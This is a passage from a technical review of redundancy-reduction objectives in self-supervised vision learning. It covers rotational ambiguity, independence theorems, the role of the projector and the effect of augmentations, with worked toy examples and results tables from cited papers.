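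Sparsity doesn't automatically favour units that each represent one concept either. In the dog example, a penalty on total activity, like the one in a sparse autoencoder, would favour the mixed units, because |u| + |v| is always √2 ≈ 1.41, while |a| + |b| is always 2. If instead each concept has the value 1 in 5% of images and 0 in the rest, independently of the other, the total activity averages 0.100 for separate units and 0.138 for mixed ones. So Barlow's later preference for rarely active elements helps to separate concepts only if the concepts are rare.

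Real concepts are often correlated, which is a further problem for all three conditions on relations between units. Boats, for example, tend to appear with water. If "boat" and "water" are equally common and have a correlation of 0.5, giving each its own unit incurs a redundancy penalty. Units that represent their sum and their difference are uncorrelated, because the covariance of a + b and a − b is Var(a) − Var(b), which is zero when the variances are equal. The mixed code therefore has the lowest penalty, and strict whitening would forbid giving each concept its own unit.

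### Penalising redundancy beyond pairs

*Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether removing redundancy beyond pairwise correlation improves a network. It measured redundancy in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest is the average absolute correlation between pairs of units. Linear redundancy is the share of a unit's variance that the best linear combination of all the other units can predict, averaged over units. Non-linear redundancy is the same quantity with a small neural network as the predictor.

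Average correlation can be tiny even when linear redundancy is at its maximum. If a network has 100 independent units and one more that is their sum, scaled to variance 1, the average correlation among the 101 units is only 0.002. But every unit can be computed exactly from the other 100, so linear redundancy is 1. Low average correlation in a wide embedding is therefore weak evidence that its units carry separate information. Linear and non-linear redundancy can also differ, as with the units a, b and ab, which score 0 on the linear measure and 1 on the non-linear one.

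The training method that Zollikofer and colleagues propose, SSLPM, revives Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation. It keeps the invariance term of Barlow Twins and replaces the correlation penalty with an opponent:

1. Hide a random half of the embedding's values.
2. Train the opponent to predict the hidden values from the visible ones.
3. Adjust the encoder and projector to make those predictions worse, while keeping the two views in agreement.

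In one version the opponent is a ridge regression, a linear predictor that has an exact solution and can combine any number of units. In another it is a neural network, which is trained for up to 500 steps per encoder step and can exploit non-linear relations if it has more than one layer.

A small encoder, ResNet-18, was trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With a linear classifier, the ridge version reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.2% on the ImageNet subset, about the same as Barlow Twins (92.2% and 80.3%). The version with a three-layer opponent did much worse, at 86.7% and 64.3%. Without any redundancy penalty, accuracy was 77.7% and 50.8%.

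Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that removing higher-order redundancy helps accuracy. That is fair, but their experiment doesn't show that removing it is useless. Training removed less redundancy as they made the opponent deeper, so the poor scores come from networks in which the method had largely failed to reduce redundancy. The version with a one-layer opponent is more informative. On CIFAR-10 it had less redundancy on all three measures than the ridge version and the versions with deeper opponents, but it scored 90.4%, below the ridge version.

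The experiment measured accuracy and redundancy but did not examine what single units respond to, so it leaves open whether any of these networks had cleaner units. The dog example gives a reason to doubt it. When u is √2 or −√2, v is 0. When u is 0, v is equally likely to be √2 or −√2, so the best guess under squared error is again 0. Even the most powerful opponent scored by squared error can do no better than guess 0 every time. The non-linear redundancy of u and v is therefore zero even though they share one bit of information, and SSLPM would put no pressure on the network to separate them.

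### Recovering the factors up to a rotation

Theoretical work on identifiability starts from the other end. It assumes that the data come from a definite set of factors and asks whether training must recover them. The theorem of Klindt and colleagues makes these assumptions:

1. N independent factors, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, generate every input through an unknown function that may be highly non-linear.
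2. Between one view and the other, each factor z changes to ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise. The correlation ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every factor.
3. The embedding has exactly N units and a standard Gaussian distribution, and training achieves the best possible agreement between views.

The embedding must then equal Qz for some rotation or reflection Q. The proof splits each unit into a part that is linear in the factors, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. In this setting, the part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between views. With ρ = 0.9, a linear unit has a correlation of 0.9, a purely quadratic unit has 0.81, and a unit with its variance split equally between the two has 0.855. Agreement between views is therefore highest only when every unit is linear in the factors, and N uncorrelated linear units with variance 1 can only be a rotation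 or reflection of the N factors. This step uses only the covariances, so the argument covers VICReg's ideal solution as well as LeJEPA's. It can't determine which rotation or reflection the network has learned, because the covariances are the same for all of them.

Klindt and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with up to 4,096 factors, scrambled by an invertible neural network. They measured recovery with R², the share of the factors' variance that a linear map from the embedding can reproduce. With up to 2,048 factors, both SIGReg and VICReg stayed above 0.999, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for a linear map from the scrambled inputs. With 4,096 factors and a batch size of 256, both fell to about 0.66, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 brought SIGReg back to 0.999. The simulated encoder had the right architecture to undo the scrambling, so the simulations tested the objectives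 under favourable conditions.

The assumption that all factors share one ρ affects which concepts the network represents. Suppose a slow factor has ρ = 0.99 and a faster one has ρ = 0.95. The square of the slow factor has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98 across views, which is higher than the fast factor's. With a limited number of units, the best solution to the redundancy objective uses one unit for the slow factor and another for its square, and drops the fast factor. The covariance penalty doesn't prevent this, because the slow factor and its square are uncorrelated. Klindt and colleagues observed the same substitution in their experiments.

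The Gaussian assumption is just as restrictive. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, for independent factors that change by additive noise, the linear guarantee holds only when the factors are Gaussian. When they varied the shape of the distribution in simulations, recovery was best for the Gaussian, and VICReg lost accuracy sooner than SIGReg for heavy-tailed factors. They defend the assumption on the grounds that task-relevant quantities are often sums of many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian, but they call this an argument, not evidence. Interpretability researchers expect many concepts to be absent from most images. The values of such concepts are not Gaussian, because they are usually zero and occasionally large. This departure from the Gaussian could reveal the right axes, but it also means the theorem no longer guarantees linear recovery.

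Some factors, such as a camera's viewing direction, are points on a sphere rather than positions on a line. The two joint angles of a robot arm are a point on a torus, with one circle for each joint. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theorem to spaces like these. The embedding must follow the same distribution as the factors, on the same shape, and the factors' coordinates must be the functions that change most slowly between views. Training then recovers the factors up to the rotations and reflections that map the shape onto itself.

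Every rotation maps a sphere onto itself, so the ambiguity is as large as before. For the torus it is much smaller. The arm's two angles take up four units, a cosine and a sine for each joint. The allowed transformations can turn or flip each circle, or swap the circles, but they can't blend one joint with the other, so each unit depends on only one joint. This benefit requires knowing the shape of the factors before training, which nobody does for photographs in general.

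In experiments with rendered images, Nicollier and colleagues got R² values of 0.995 or more when the target matched the factors, although only five of ten runs succeeded for the torus. Training towards a Gaussian gave 0.669 for the sphere and 0.493 for the torus. These values were lower partly because the Gaussian target had only two units. But in a larger test with 128 dimensions, the Gaussian embedding had enough units and still reached only 0.795, compared with 0.967 for the matching target.

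Information about an agent's actions doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) cites a related guarantee for models of controlled systems that also holds only up to an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection.

### What a probe finds and a single unit hides

A linear probe works equally well on an embedding after it is rotated. If a probe with weights w predicts a concept from an embedding z by computing wᵀz, then a probe with weights Qw computes the same value from the rotated embedding Qz, because (Qw)ᵀ(Qz) = wᵀz. Qw and w have the same length, so this is true even if the probe penalises large weights.

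When a random rotation mixes 2,048 factors, the typical correlation between one unit and one factor is 1/√2,048, or about 0.02, but a linear map could still recover every factor perfectly. An R² of 0.999 is therefore compatible with units that are almost useless individually.

Looking at the images that activate a unit most strongly can mislead in a subtler way. The top images for u all show dogs indoors, so a researcher would probably label the unit "indoor dog". The label fits those images but leaves out most of the unit's behavior. A dog outdoors and an empty room both give 0, and a landscape without a dog gives a strongly negative value. Intervening on u doesn't separate the two concepts either. Setting u to 0 for a dog indoors leaves both units at 0, which erases the evidence about both the dog and the room.

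A probe avoids these problems, but only for concepts that someone has labelled in advance. Inspecting units one by one was supposed to reveal the unlabelled concepts. This can work only if training includes something that a rotation would change, such as requiring units to be non-negative or, as Zheng and colleagues do, favouring units that each affect few parts of the input.

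## What the discarded projector absorbs

A rotation could matter in the projector. Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise correlation in the embedding, which is the projector's output, but people keep the representation, which is its input. The layers between them are nonlinear. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating its inputs changes the correlations between its outputs. Bardes and colleagues designed VICReg's projector to remove whatever differs between two views, and to expand the representation nonlinearly so that decorrelating the embedding would reduce nonlinear as well as linear dependence between the representation's units.

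The dog example shows how this could work. The mixed units u and v are uncorrelated, but after a ReLU, u is positive only for a dog indoors and v only for a dog outdoors. They are never positive together, so their correlation becomes −1/3. The clean units a and b are independent, so they stay uncorrelated after a ReLU. A correlation penalty placed directly after the ReLU would therefore favour the clean code.

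### From decorrelation to independence

Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) turned this idea into a theorem in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which in effect applies many nonlinear functions to each of two units and adds up the squared covariances between the results. The sum is zero when the units are independent and, if the family of functions is rich enough, positive otherwise.

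The calculation doesn't list the functions. For N images it is

HSIC = Tr(K₁HK₂H) / (N − 1)²

Each entry of the table K₁ compares the first unit's values for two images. With the Gaussian kernel that Mialon and colleagues use, the entry is 1 if the values are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. K₂ does the same for the second unit, H subtracts averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. HSIC is high when images with similar values on one unit also tend to have similar values on the other.

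The theorem concerns a projector with random weights that alternates linear layers with nonlinearities applied to one unit at a time. According to the theorem, minimising VICReg's variance and covariance terms at the output makes every pair of units at the input independent. The proof has three parts:

1. Suppose the projector applies the same set of nonlinear functions to each unit separately. The squared covariances between one unit's outputs and another's then add up to the HSIC of the two units, for a kernel defined by those functions. With many random functions, this kernel comes close to one that detects every kind of dependence.
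2. A very wide linear layer with random weights is nearly orthogonal, because the dot product of two long random weight vectors is close to zero. Penalising covariance after such a layer amounts to penalising it before the layer. A purely linear projector can therefore decorrelate its inputs but not make them independent.
3. In the full projector, the penalty after the last nonlinearity makes the outputs of the preceding linear layer pairwise independent. Mialon and colleagues cite a theorem by Pierre Comon to carry this independence back through the linear layer, and then repeat the argument down to the input.

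The step back through the linear layer is doubtful. A layer that rotates by 45 degrees can turn u and v, which are not independent, into the independent units a and b. Comon's theorem concerns mixtures of mutually independent sources, and a representation need not be such a mixture. Symmetry is also a problem. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution, which favours no direction, the average penalty over many draws is the same for a representation and for every rotation of it. Mialon and colleagues instead draw their weights uniformly from an interval, which slightly favours some directions.

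A second gap is that the theorem assumes a fixed random projector, while Barlow Twins and VICReg train theirs. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that training uses the projector mainly to make the views agree, and that its weights stay close enough to their random starting values for the theorem's conclusion to hold approximately.

### Dependence in trained networks

Mialon and colleagues trained the same encoder with several methods for 100 epochs to see how independent the units of real representations are. One method, DINO, trains a student network to match a slowly changing teacher and has no correlation penalty.

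| Method | HSIC | Pairs that pass an independence test | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.30 | 38% | 67.8% |
| VICReg | 0.39 | 34% | 68.4% |
| SimCLR | 0.40 | 36% | 67.7% |
| DINO | 0.38 | 35% | 70.4% |
| Trained with labels | 0.20 | 33% | 78.1% |

Barlow Twins has the least dependence of the four self-supervised methods, which is consistent with the theorem. But VICReg is level with SimCLR and DINO, which have no explicit correlation penalty, and the network trained with labels has a lower HSIC than all four. The share of independent pairs hardly varies. These figures don't show that redundancy objectives make the units of a representation unusually independent.

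The HSIC values are also rough. Computing HSIC for all 2,048 units takes too much compute, so Mialon and colleagues used ten units at a time, which gives 45 pairs out of about 2.1 million, and averaged over several such samples. They report a significance level of 0.5 for the independence test. Unless this is a misprint for 0.05, the test would reject independence for about half of all truly independent pairs. The HSIC values must have been rescaled, since the formula can't give much more than 0.25 with a Gaussian kernel, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. Even these need care, because in a separate comparison of projectors, VICReg with the same projector size and accuracy has an HSIC of 0.30, which would put it level with Barlow Twins.

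The second comparison tests the theorem more directly because it varies the projector while keeping VICReg's loss the same. In the rows below, every projector is 8,192 units wide, and the random ones are redrawn at every training step.

| Projector | HSIC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 48.6% |
| Random, linear | 0.14 | 53.6% |
| Random, one nonlinear layer | 0.06 | 50.9% |
| Random, three layers | 0.56 | 52.8% |
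| Learned, one layer | 0.17 | 58.4% |
| Learned, three layers | 0.30 | 68.4% |

The random projector with one nonlinear layer gives by far the lowest dependence, as the theory predicts. The theorem should also cover the random three-layer projector, yet that projector leaves more dependence than using none. Mialon and colleagues suggest that the penalty constrains the layers below less tightly as the projector gets deeper. The random linear projector lowers HSIC to 0.14 even though it can only decorrelate, so most of the improvement may come from decorrelation.

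The most accurate network has a learned three-layer projector, yet its HSIC is five times that of the network with a random one-layer projector. Widening a learned projector from 512 to 8,192 units lowered HSIC from 0.42 to 0.31 and raised accuracy from 63.5% to 68.4%. Raising the weight of the covariance term from 2 to 12 had no clear effect on HSIC, which moved up and down between 0.28 and 0.42. If the penalty reached the representation in full, a sixfold increase should have had a clearer effect.

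### Separating mixed signals

Mialon and colleagues also tested whether a random projector recovers the right axes when those axes are known. They linearly mixed six artificial signals, two of them noise, much as several microphones in a room each record a different mixture of the same voices. Recovering the original signals from such mixtures is called independent component analysis. Whitening the mixtures recovers the signals only up to an unknown rotation.

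The encoder in this test was a single linear map, followed by a random nonlinear projector with a variance and covariance penalty on its output. Training used no views or agreement term. The recovered signals correlated with the originals at 0.9986, compared with 0.8074 for whitening alone and 0.9998 for FastICA, a standard algorithm for this problem. So a correlation penalty behind a random nonlinear projector can resolve the rotation, at least in this small case. Selection may have helped, because Mialon and colleagues kept the training settings whose recovered signals had the lowest measured mutual dependence, which would be impractical with 2,048 units.

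The random-projector method did much worse on post-nonlinear mixtures than on linear ones. In a post-nonlinear mixture, each mixed signal also passes through its own nonlinear function, and pairwise independence no longer guarantees recovery of the original signals. The correlation with the originals was 0.8465, barely above the 0.8311 of FastICA, which is not designed for this case. Anica, which trains an adversary to enforce mutual independence, reached 0.9794. With real audio, the random-projector method scored 0.8706, below plain whitening at 0.9046. An image encoder has to undo something at least as complicated as a post-nonlinear mixture, so the success with linear mixtures is weak evidence about Barlow Twins or VICReg.

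When Mialon and colleagues trained the projector as well, the method failed to recover independent sources. They concluded that training the projector to lower the covariance penalty is counterproductive, but that a learned projector helps make views agree.

### When the projector does the decorrelating

The failure with a learned projector has a simple explanation: the projector can remove the correlations itself and leave the encoder as it is. Hansen, Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Deciphering Barlow Twins*, prove that this is possible for a version of the Barlow Twins loss that doesn't divide by the units' standard deviations. With a linear projector W, the cross-correlation matrix is then

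C̃ = WSWᵀ

Here S is the average of yyᵀ over all images, and y is the sum of the encoder's outputs for all possible views of one image. Both views come from the same set of random alterations, so S is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues for any encoder weights. If all its eigenvalues are positive, choosing W = S^(−1/2) makes C̃ the identity matrix and the loss zero. Even an encoder with random weights can meet this condition, so the encoder need not learn anything. A linear projector can bring the loss to zero this way only if the embedding is no wider than the representation, but Hansen and colleagues point out that a nonlinear projector is more flexible.

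Normalisation rules this solution out. Suppose a unit has variance 1 and its values for the two views have covariance 0.25. Doubling the unit's output raises the covariance to 1, which satisfies the unnormalised loss even though the values are no more correlated than before. Dividing by the standard deviations cancels the doubling and leaves a correlation of 0.25. Hansen and colleagues show that the correlation can reach 1 only if the unit gives the same value for every view of an image. A correlation of 1 means that z_A = a·z_B + b with a > 0. The same equation must hold when the views are swapped, so z_B = a·z_A + b, and subtracting one equation from the other gives z_A = z_B.

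They conclude that normalisation, not redundancy reduction, makes Barlow Twins effective. Their paper has no experiments, but the ablations by Zbontar and colleagues partly support this conclusion. Accuracy fell sharply without normalisation, but also with normalisation and no redundancy penalty. So redundancy reduction isn't enough by itself, but it contributes a good deal.

The proof by Hansen and colleagues doesn't contradict the theorem of Mialon and colleagues, because a fixed random projector can't adapt, so only the encoder can lower the penalty. The disagreement is about the conjecture that a learned projector behaves much like a random one. A short calculation shows that the loss itself gives no reason to expect this. Let h be the representation and W₁ the weights of the projector's first layer. If the encoder outputs Qh instead of h, for some rotation Q, and the first layer uses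 W₁Qᵀ instead of W₁, then the layer computes

W₁QᵀQh = W₁h

A learned projector can compensate for any rotation of the representation, leaving the embedding and the normalised loss unchanged. The loss therefore favours no particular axes in the representation. Any preference must come from elsewhere, such as the encoder's ReLU layers or the path that training takes.

Some decorrelation does reach the encoder. Bardes and colleagues report that decorrelating VICReg's embedding also decorrelates its representation, an effect they call non-trivial. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) compared the covariance matrices before and after SimCLR's projector in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. The matrix was close to diagonal after the projector but lacked the diagonal pattern before it. They say the decorrelation passes back only partially. SimCLR has no explicit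 correlation penalty, so this is indirect evidence about Barlow Twins, although the two losses are closely related.

Removing the projector, so that the penalty acts directly on the representation, doesn't solve the problem. Manna and colleagues found that Barlow Twins without a projector concentrates its variance in a few directions, even more so than SimCLR without one. In SimCLR, the damage was largely confined to the encoder's last layer. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer seems to act as a makeshift projector.

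### How the representation and the embedding differ

Findings about the embedding may not hold for the representation, because the projector can absorb so much. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) measured how much a linear probe can read from each layer. For self-supervised methods, ImageNet accuracy was up to 30 points lower at the end of the projector than at the end of the encoder. They also trained SimCLR on rendered scenes with controlled object rotation, floor colour, and spotlight colour and position. All of these properties were easiest to read before the projector. When they generated images from each layer of another SimCLR network, images from the encoder's output preserved a golden retriever's breed, but those from the projector's last layers did not.

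Measurements on the encoder's output (the representation) and the projector's output (the embedding) aren't interchangeable. When Bordes and colleagues varied the learning rate of Barlow Twins, the probe's accuracy changed considerably on the embedding but stayed almost constant on the representation. The best layer also depended on the task. For SimCLR, it was the encoder's output for ImageNet but the first projector layer for satellite images.

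Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, explain why discarding the projector helps. Let Y be the labels of a later task, Z₁ the representation, Z₂ the embedding and R the target of the self-supervised loss. Writing I for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, they prove that

I(Y; Z₁) ≥ I(Z₁; R) − I(Z₁; Z₂) + I(R; Y)

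The bound improves when the embedding shares less information with the representation, as long as the representation still carries the information relevant to the loss. A good projector should therefore filter out whatever is irrelevant to the loss. In tests with SimCLR and many different projectors, estimates of this bound rose and fell with accuracy. The argument is about how much information each layer holds and doesn't constrain single units.

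The two outputs also organise concepts differently. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, cut single objects out of photographs, without their backgrounds, and passed them through released networks. They checked whether objects that often appear in the same scene, such as a fork and a spoon, had similar outputs. For VICReg, the rank correlation between similarity and co-occurrence in one set of scenes was 0.03 in the representation, up to 0.17 inside the projector and −0.03 at its last layer. Over the same layers, accuracy at recognising an object's category from a single example fell from 87.4% to 72.8%.

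The middle of VICReg's projector therefore groups objects more by setting, while the encoder groups them more by category. A likely reason is that two random crops of a photograph can show different objects, and the agreement term pulls their representations together. Aubret and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in DINO, BYOL and the contrastive method MoCo v3, so the correlation penalty is probably not the cause.

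*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares released networks on gradually altered images and finds a difference that does seem specific to redundancy objectives. DINO's projector reduced the spread caused by image rotation by a factor of more than 1,000, while VICReg's left it almost unchanged. From before the projector to after it, the cosine similarity between original and rotated images fell by about 0.37 in VICReg and 0.36 in Barlow Twins, but rose by 0.34 in DINO. Chaudhry infers that the projectors of VICReg and Barlow Twins absorb the effects of decorrelation, which lets the encoder keep different views of an image close together.

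This is plausible, but cosine similarity is an awkward measure here. The encoder's outputs in VICReg and Barlow Twins are never negative, which makes the representations of any two images look fairly similar. Embedding units can take either sign, so similarity can fall even when the projector hasn't pushed the views apart. Neither method rotates images during training. Both do train with blur and changes of hue, and similarity dropped by only about 0.05 for blur but by about 0.4 for hue.

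## How augmentations decide which concepts survive

Barlow Twins often changes the hue of its training images but never rotates them, so the two views of a photograph may differ in colour but always have the same side up. These choices affect which concepts the network keeps, because the invariance term favours properties that survive cropping and recolouring. Thousands of copies of the most stable property would satisfy that term, but the redundancy term penalises copies, so other units have to encode something else, even if it varies more between views.

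### The directions that agree most

For a linear network, this selection has an exact solution. Let x_A and x_B be two views of an image, written as lists of pixel values with mean zero. Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels within a view, and Γ is the average of x_A x_Bᵀ over all images. A unit with weights w outputs wᵀx. Its agreement, the correlation between its values for the two views, is

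ρ(w) = wᵀΓw / wᵀΣw

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best weights:

Γw = ρΣw

This equation has several solutions w₁, w₂, …, ordered from highest agreement to lowest. Solutions with different agreements have uncorrelated outputs, both within a view and between views. The best solution for the first unit is w₁. The second unit must be uncorrelated with the first, so its best solution is w₂, and so on. K units therefore keep the K directions on which the views agree most.

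Statisticians call this canonical correlation analysis. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) traces it to Harold Hotelling, whose examples in 1936 included schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores. *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) proves that a linear Barlow Twins network has the same solution as canonical correlation analysis.

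Canonical correlation analysis ranks directions by agreement and ignores their strength. Karakasis and Saad illustrate this with two mobile phone masts. Each mast receives strong signals from phones close to it and much fainter ones from phones near the boundary between the two areas. The method can pick out the faint signals because only they reach both masts.

### Shape, size and colour in two units

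Suppose that images vary in an object's shape, size and colour, which are independent and each have variance 1. After random cropping and recolouring, the correlation between two views of the same image is 0.95 for shape, 0.6 for size (because crops zoom in by different amounts) and 0.05 for colour. The network has two units, which must be uncorrelated. If a unit's values for the two views have correlation ρ, the mean squared difference between them, once standardised, is 2(1 − ρ). Minimising the total difference across both units therefore means maximising the sum of their correlations.

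| Contents of the two units | Total agreement |
|---|---|
| Shape in both (not allowed) | 1.90 |
| Shape and size | 1.55 |
| Shape and colour | 1.00 |
| Size and colour | 0.65 |

The network's output keeps shape and size but loses colour. Rotating shape and size into mixtures gives the same total, so the calculation shows which properties survive but not which unit encodes them. Without the ban on correlated units, both units would encode shape, so decorrelation is the reason size survives, though it does not preserve colour.

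Changing the augmentation can make the network represent colour again, even with the same loss. If milder recolouring raises colour's agreement to 0.9, shape and colour total 1.85, and the network drops size instead.

With a third unit, a linear network would have room for all three properties. A deep network might not, because it can use the extra unit for a nonlinear function of shape instead, as Klindt and colleagues observed. Under their assumptions, nine uncorrelated functions of shape, including shape itself, agree better than size does, and 58 agree better than colour. A wide embedding can therefore still leave colour out.

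The example also depends on exact decorrelation. Under the Barlow Twins loss with λ = 0.005, encoding shape in both units gives a loss of 0.014, while encoding shape in one and size in the other gives 0.163, so the penalty is too weak to keep both units from encoding shape. But in an embedding of 8,192 units, making every unit a copy of shape would give a loss of about 300,000.

### Views as points on a graph

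Balestriero and LeCun extend the analysis to networks flexible enough to give any output for any view. Treat every view as a point, and link two points if they are views of the same image. Let Gᵢⱼ be 1 if points i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and let D be the diagonal matrix that counts each point's links. Apart from a constant factor, VICReg's invariance term is then

Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² = 2 Tr(ZᵀLZ), where L = D − G

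If the variance and covariance terms are exactly zero, minimising this expression is the same problem as Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that assigns coordinates to the points on a graph so that linked points stay close. Barlow Twins corresponds to a nonlinear form of canonical correlation analysis. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for VICReg, Barlow Twins and SimCLR, a linear classifier can fit a set of labels perfectly if and only if those labels are combinations of patterns in the graph.

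In ordinary training, however, the graph contains too many patterns to determine the result. Each view is linked only to other views of the same image, so every image forms a separate piece, and any function that is constant on each piece has perfect agreement. "Contains a dog" is roughly such a function, but so is an arbitrary list that assigns +1 to half of the images and −1 to the rest. A million training images allow a million independent functions of this kind, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Karakasis and Saad similarly warn that when the networks are flexible enough, they can produce a high correlation between two views that share nothing concrete.

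Simon and colleagues conclude that the model and how it is optimised must determine which of the equally good solutions is learned. A convolutional network, for instance, can compute "contains a dog" for new images far more easily than it can memorise an arbitrary list.

Balestriero and LeCun also recommend VICReg with a low invariance weight when the views don't suit the later task. VICReg can then use spare dimensions for information that isn't in the graph, whereas Barlow Twins and SimCLR use only as many dimensions as the graph supplies. This advantage should matter mainly when the graph has few groups, such as when it links all images of the same class. If every image has its own group, the graph supplies far more dimensions than an embedding has, so none are spare.

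### The order of learning

In the linear version of Barlow Twins that Simon and colleagues solved, the network learns one direction at a time. Direction j appears after a time of about

τⱼ = −log(sⱼ²γⱼ) / (8γⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the direction's small starting weight, and γⱼ is its agreement multiplied by its variance. With starting weights of 0.001, a network in the example above would take 1.6 times as long to learn size as to learn shape, and 23 times as long to learn colour. By then, shape and size would already fill both units.

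The loss alone wouldn't rule out colour in this version, because it doesn't standardise the units and larger weights can make up for low agreement. A network that represents shape and colour can reach zero loss, as can one that represents shape and size, but its squared weights add up to 21.1 instead of 2.7. Simon and colleagues prove that the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights uses the directions with the highest γ, and training from small initial weights finds this solution.

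Because γ includes variance, a network can learn a property that changes many pixels before other properties, even if the views agree on it poorly. For an extremely wide network, the same equations apply with the pixels replaced by a set of functions that the architecture determines, so the architecture directly influences which properties the network learns early.

The theory only partly describes real networks. Simon and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 encoder with a 50-unit embedding and predicted the embedding's directions from the trained network's weights. The predicted directions covered a little over half of the space that the embedding spanned. Embeddings from different self-supervised methods overlapped each other to a similar degree, so the methods seem to learn many of the same functions despite their different losses.

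### Taking augmentations away

Zbontar and colleagues removed augmentations from Barlow Twins step by step. Like SimCLR, the method was sensitive to losing some of them, while BYOL is more robust. They suggest that this sensitivity could be an advantage, because the choice of distortions gives more control over what Barlow Twins learns.

*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL, measured the effect of each augmentation on ImageNet accuracy. Removing all colour changes lowered SimCLR from 67.9% to 45.7% and BYOL from 72.5% to 63.4%. Removing horizontal flips lowered each method's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Cropping matters even more. In *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026), BYOL fell from 70.7% to 33.8% without cropping, but reached 55.3% with cropping alone.

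Training on recoloured images helps a network recognise objects better. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so without recolouring the network can match them by colour and has less need to encode shape.

A covariance-based loss doesn't always make a method this sensitive to its augmentations. *TiCo* (2022) introduces such a loss and reports a drop of 11.3 points when cropping is the only augmentation, compared with 27.7 for SimCLR. Other parts of a method must therefore affect its sensitivity.

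### Varying the loss and the augmentation separately

*Augmentations vs Algorithms* (Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues, 2024) trained six methods with five sets of augmentations and repeated each run five times. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the four methods that use the same encoder. MoCo v2 is contrastive, and SwAV assigns images to clusters. Multi-crop adds several small crops of each image to the usual views.

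| Augmentation | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo v2 | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 43.6% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 21.4% |
| Cropping and colour | 65.4% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| Multi-crop | 71.2% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 74.6% |

Morningstar and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss has little effect on accuracy. Of the improvement from SimCLR to the later method DINO, they attribute about 5 points to augmentations, 2 to a larger model and 2 to algorithmic changes other than the loss. With multi-crop, the four methods in the table are within 3.4 points of one another. But with cropping alone they differ by up to 44 points, so the conclusion holds only when the augmentations are good. Morningstar and colleagues left out Barlow Twins and VICReg because neither had clearly improved on the best results of its time.

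Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) did include both redundancy objectives in *Planckian Jitter*. They replaced the usual recolouring, which can turn a yellow flower blue or grey, with realistic changes of lighting, such as from lamplight to daylight. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested them on those classes and on 102 kinds of flower.

| Method | CIFAR-100: usual → realistic | Flowers: usual → realistic |
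|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 56.6% → 52.7% | 40.8% → 54.5% |
| VICReg | 65.2% → 59.2% | 49.5% → 50.9% |
| SimCLR | 57.0% → 47.8% | 35.3% → 45.0% |
| SimSiam | 59.9% → 47.3% | 30.0% → 42.8% |

With all four losses, realistic lighting improved flower recognition and worsened general object recognition. The networks also held different information. Joining the outputs of the two Barlow Twins networks gave 62.9% on CIFAR-100 and 62.6% on flowers, better than either network alone.

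The loss may also affect which concepts survive. With the usual recolouring, Barlow Twins and SimCLR perform equally well on CIFAR-100, but Barlow Twins scores 5.5 points higher on flowers. Its correlation penalty may have preserved some colour information that SimCLR lost. This evidence is only suggestive, because Zini and colleagues report no error ranges and the two methods differ in more than this penalty.

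Zini and colleagues also tested single units for colour sensitivity. They took the image patches that activated a unit most strongly, converted them to greyscale, and counted the unit as colour-sensitive if its total activation fell by more than a quarter. Networks trained with the usual recolouring had far fewer such units. Augmentations can therefore change what individual units respond to, as well as what a probe can decode.

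The benefit for flowers disappeared with larger images. With training on full-size ImageNet photographs, the usual recolouring scored 93.2% on flowers and realistic lighting scored 90.3%. Realistic lighting still did better on surface textures, at 77.4% against 71.4%. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are enough to identify a flower when the image is sharp.

### Signal and nuisance

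Theorists use "signal" for the information that helps to predict one view from another, and "nuisance" for the rest. *VJEPA* (2026) compares predictive training with training a network to reconstruct its input. A network trained to reconstruct has to encode nuisance, because every missing detail makes the copy worse, while one trained to predict can drop nuisance without making its predictions worse.

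A predictive network doesn't have to drop nuisance, however. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, study a signal s that changes somewhat at random between views, together with nuisance that is unrelated from one view to the next. They analyse a general objective that approximates those of SimCLR and VICReg. If the changes in the signal are Gaussian and training reaches the best possible value, then

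s = Az + b

for some matrix A and vector b, where z is the embedding. A linear probe can therefore recover the whole signal. The embedding needs at least as many units as the signal has dimensions. If it has more, the spare ones can hold nuisance, and the pressure to spread embeddings out should in principle encourage this.

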